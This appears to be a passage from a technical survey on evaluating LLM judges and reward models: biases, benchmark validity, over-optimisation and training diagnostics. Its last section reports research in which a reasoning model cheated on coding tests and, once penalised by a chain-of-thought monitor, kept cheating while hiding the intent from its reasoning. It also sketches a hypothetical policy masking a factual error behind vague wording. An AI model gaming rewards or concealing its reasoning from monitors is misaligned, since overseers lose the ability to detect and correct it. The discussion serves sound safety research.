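A judge can reach a correct verdict for the wrong reason. If it prefers the true answer because it is longer, it will get the next pair wrong when the false answer is longer. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o read the explanations of six judges and check whether each correct verdict rested on the right criterion. Counting only the verdicts that passed this check lowered accuracy by about 20 points on average. This is a rough estimate, because GPT-4o itself scored only 45.8% on the benchmark.

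*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests knowledge more directly. Its factuality part has 475 prompts from real users, each with one accurate response and three inaccurate ones, so chance accuracy is again 25%. Some responses came from models told to make subtle factual errors. Two language models labelled each response independently, and the researchers kept a label only if both agreed, then checked a sample of the kept labels by hand. Requiring agreement would not remove errors that both models made.

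Among the leading models, a judge with 72 billion parameters had the highest factuality score, 87.2%. Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored 84.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best mathematics score of the leading models, 89.8%, but scored only 75.5% on factuality, so a model that is good at checking calculations is not necessarily good at checking facts. When the researchers trained their own reward models, one preference dataset produced better factuality scores, while another produced better scores for safety and staying on topic.

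Newer tests show that high average scores can hide poor performance on hard cases. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges classified answers as accurate or inaccurate. With a basic prompt, they were 96.6% accurate overall but only 61.8% accurate on ambiguous items, which accounted for 359 of the 406 errors. With a long prompt, overall accuracy was similar, at 96.0%, but the judges accepted fewer wrong answers (249, down from about 330) and rejected more correct ones (226, up from about 76).

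The direction of a judge's errors matters in training because a policy can learn to produce wrong answers that a lenient judge accepts. At their default settings, GLM-5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were almost equally accurate (96.7% and 96.5%), but 86% of GLM's errors were lenient, compared with 54% of Haiku's. Haiku would be the safer choice if rewarding wrong answers did more harm than discouraging right ones, and GLM would be safer if it did less.

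Most of these benchmarks score finished responses. In *LRBench and Judge-R1*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues also test how well judges assess the reasoning behind a response when that reasoning depends on long documents. Their collection has more than 100,000 annotated examples from medicine, law and academic reviewing.

### Order, length and other superficial features

A judge's verdict can depend on things unrelated to quality, such as the order of the responses. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 16 judges by reversing the order of the two responses. The median judge changed its verdict 9% of the time on MT-Bench and 17% of the time on JudgeBench, which is harder. Llama 3.3 70B went from 7.7% to 25.3%, and GPT-4o-mini from 12.7% to 38.0%. Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed their verdicts less often on the harder benchmark, so the problem may be getting smaller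 in the strongest judges.

Judges of computer code have similar weaknesses. *CodeJudgeBench* (2026) reports that all 26 judges it tested were sensitive to things such as the order of responses, variable names and misleading comments. Comments don't affect how a program runs, so a judge that relies on them is grading a description of the code. A response to a factual question can mislead a judge in the same way by asserting that its claims are well established.

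Adding judges doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. Xu and colleagues combined the verdicts of three judges by majority vote, but the result was rarely more accurate than the best single judge, because the judges agreed little more often than they would by chance. Asking one judge ten times and taking the most common verdict also made little difference. Most judges became less accurate as the documents or responses got longer, which is a particular problem for research reports.

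A consistent bias damages training more than random noise does. If a judge makes random mistakes on 10% of responses, the mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of examples. If it always scores longer responses slightly higher, every update pushes the policy toward longer responses. Judging each pair in both orders, as Ma and colleagues did, removes most of the order bias but requires twice as many judgments. Length bias is harder to correct because a longer answer is sometimes better.

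### Whether benchmark scores predict a better policy

A reward model can choose among finished responses or train a policy. Its benchmark scores predict how well it chooses responses much better than they predict how well it trains a policy.

Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses to questions from seven tests. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of its choices, and the factuality part of the benchmark had the strongest correlation. But the correlation was weaker for PopQA, the test that depends most directly on recalling facts. Jin and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.80 between reward models' scores on their multi-hop questions and the gains from using those models to choose among 32 responses. They used only seven reward models, and a single correlation of 0.80 from so few has a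 95% confidence interval from about 0.12 to 0.97.

Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy using PPO with each of 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training, and a version trained with DPO on the same kind of preference data averaged 60.3. PPO also reached about 60.3 with every reward model that suited the policy and scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark. A very low benchmark score was a warning sign, but above 49.8 a higher score made little difference.

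The match between the reward model and the policy mattered more than the benchmark score. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy because they had started from a different language model. Results were also worse when the reward model had learned from different prompts than those used to train the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the method behind a successful reward model to their own model, instead of downloading the top-ranked one.

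Other comparisons also found that benchmark scores are a poor guide to the results of training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the best reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench produced worse policies. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models adapt to individual users, reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between its scores and the results of PPO. That is low, but higher than the 0.03 and 0.14 it reports for two older benchmarks.

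*R-Align* (2026) compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that scored similarly on three benchmarks, and used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and following instructions, but with RRM-32B its average score on those tests fell sharply.

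This is probably because training moves the policy away from the responses in a benchmark. When a reward model chooses the best of 16 responses, only its mistakes on those 16 can affect the choice. During training, the policy can learn to produce new responses that the reward model overrates. A benchmark built the same way as the reward model's training data, like OpenReward's test pairs, is even less likely to reveal such mistakes.

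The spread of the scores also matters, according to work by Razin and colleagues that Malik and colleagues cite. If a reward model ranks every response correctly but gives them nearly identical scores, a policy trained on the raw differences learns slowly. GRPO enlarges small differences when it divides by the standard deviation, but this also enlarges any noise in them.

A benchmark is useful mainly for ruling out bad reward models. To choose among the rest, a developer could briefly train a policy with each one and compare the policies using a different evaluator.

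### When the score rises and quality falls

Over-optimisation occurs when a policy's score keeps rising while its true quality falls. Leo Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). (Leo Gao did not take part in the mathematics experiments described above, which came from a different group.)

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a large reward model in place of human judges, because measuring true quality with people would have been too expensive. The large model labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimised policies against the smaller models. At each stage they could compare the smaller model's score, which the policy was maximising, with the large model's score, which counted as the truth.

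They measured how far a policy had moved with d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. When they sampled n responses and kept the one with the highest reward, the true score followed a simple curve:

true score = d(α − βd)

For this method, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α reflects how much the policy gains at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors catch up. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25, values chosen for illustration:

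| Responses sampled | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.74 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3.0 | 0.75 |

Choosing the best of 22,000 responses gives about the same true quality as choosing the best of six, even though the reward model scores the best of 22,000 much higher. For reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted a similar curve with different constants, d(α − β log d), which also rises to a peak and then falls.

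Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak true score. The drift penalty did not improve the true score that a policy could reach at a given distance from its starting point, and had much the same effect as stopping training early. A language model stood in for human judges, so the exact curves may not apply to human judgements. The results still suggest that a developer can't rely on the drift penalty alone.

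Later work found the same pattern in more realistic training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of different sizes on the same policy. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its reward by writing longer responses. With a 72-billion-parameter model, response lengths were much more stable, and the policy had a higher style-adjusted score on ArenaHard, a test of chat quality. It also scored around 3% higher on competition mathematics problems, while code scores differed by less than 1%.

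Factual rewards can be over-optimised too. Amatya and colleagues tested FactGRPO, a reward that adds a factuality score to a relevance score. In biographies, the reward rose with the number of filler claims, which were supported but irrelevant, because the factuality score was much larger than the relevance score. About two fifths of the long responses contained filler, whichever training method was used. This filler is similar to the padding that Chen and colleagues at Meta had designed their reward to prevent, and including a relevance score isn't enough to prevent it if the score's weight is too small.

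### Signs to log during training

The training reward can't reveal over-optimisation by itself, because it rises in good runs and bad ones. Other measurements can, if the developer records them from the start:

| Measurement | What a change may reveal |
|---|---|
| Claims per response | A rise may mean padding with easy facts. A fall may mean that the policy avoids penalties by saying less. |
| Length and number of steps | If they rise while the number of relevant claims stays flat, the policy is probably adding empty steps or repeating itself. |
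| Refusals | A rate near zero suggests guessing. A rate near 100% suggests that the policy has stopped trying to answer. |
| Searches per question | A rise may mean that the policy gets rewarded for searching itself. A fall may mean more answers from memory. |
| Each part of the reward | If one part rises much faster than the rest, it may be the easiest to exploit. If a part never varies, it isn't working. |
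| Score from an independent evaluator | If this falls while the reward rises, the policy is over-optimising. |

Developers have to read the measurements together. In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, claims per answer rose, but the number of unsupported claims halved, so the change was an improvement. In Gao and colleagues' mathematics runs, answers became much longer and had many more steps, while accuracy suffered. To interpret refusals, the developer also needs the shares of right and wrong answers, since the policy may be refusing questions it would otherwise have guessed at or questions it could have answered correctly.

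The independent evaluator should use a different model and different sources, so that it doesn't share the scorer's weaknesses. People who check facts on the web are even better evaluators, if they have more than the few minutes per answer that Wen and colleagues allowed in their experiments.

Human checks can use a small sample of answers, but not a very small one. Suppose people check 200 answers at each of two points in training and find that about 70% are correct. If the two samples are independent, a drop of up to nine points could be due to chance. Using the same questions each time usually makes the comparison more precise.

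Using the evaluator too often is also risky. If a developer saves 50 versions of the policy and releases the one the evaluator scores highest, that choice is itself a form of optimisation, and the chosen version's score will be somewhat too high. Holding back a set of questions until the end gives a fairer estimate.

When the measurements diverge, reading the highest-reward responses is often the quickest way to find out why. A reader would easily notice the mathematics solution padded with "ready" and "nothing" as separate steps. The developer can then return to an earlier version of the policy, repair the reward and test the repaired version on the responses that exploited the original.

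### Whether to score the reasoning itself

Many process rewards for factual questions score the policy's written reasoning. The main objection, raised earlier as a conjecture, is that the policy may learn to write acceptable reasoning while something else determines its answer. This matters because developers also read the reasoning to find out what a model is doing.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks, where it learned to cheat, for example by making a program exit before the tests could fail. Its reasoning often included the plan to cheat. A weaker model, GPT-4o, detected 95% of the main kinds of cheating when given the reasoning and 60% when given only the model's actions.

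They then added a penalty whenever GPT-4o found signs of cheating in the model's reasoning. At first this reduced cheating somewhat. With more training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning, so GPT-4o no longer caught it.

To guard against this, OpenAI has since hidden the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) from its automated graders during reinforcement learning, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). This prevents the graders from directly rewarding a model for making its reasoning look better, but training on the answers may still change the reasoning, since the same parameters produce both.

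Baker and colleagues penalised signs of an intention to cheat, whereas a factual process reward penalises false statements. A policy can often earn a factual reward by learning the correct fact, but it can also earn it by leaving the fact out. Suppose a policy has wrongly learned that Marie Curie was born in Kraków, and an entailment scorer penalises it when it writes this. Further training could teach the policy that she was born in Warsaw. It could also leave the error in place and teach the policy to write "Her birthplace lies on the Vistula", which the passages support. The score improves either way, but in the second case a reader can no longer see the mistake. A developer could tell the two apart by asking the trained policy directly where Curie was born.

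Scoring reasoning has had mixed results. The step rewards in HiPRAG and ProRAG and the sentence rewards in CorVer raised accuracy by 2 to 7 points, but Gao and colleagues' uncapped process reward made the policy worse. These results all measure accuracy or efficiency, so they don't show whether the reasoning became a better or worse guide to how the model reached its answers.

Some process rewards, such as LeTS's check for repeated passages and MultiSearch's count of queries, avoid most of the conflict because they score what the policy does. A developer can also score only the claims in the final answer, as Chen and colleagues did, which keeps the reasoning available for monitoring.

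How much that matters depends on the model. If a small model answers trivia questions, developers may not need its reasoning to detect cheating, and a few more points of accuracy could justify scoring it. For a capable agent that can run programs or act on the web, monitoring the reasoning catches far more cheating than monitoring the actions, and losing that ability would be a serious drawback relative to the gains reported so far. A developer who does score such an agent's reasoning can plant hints in some questions before and after training, and measure whether the agent still mentions the hints that change its answers.
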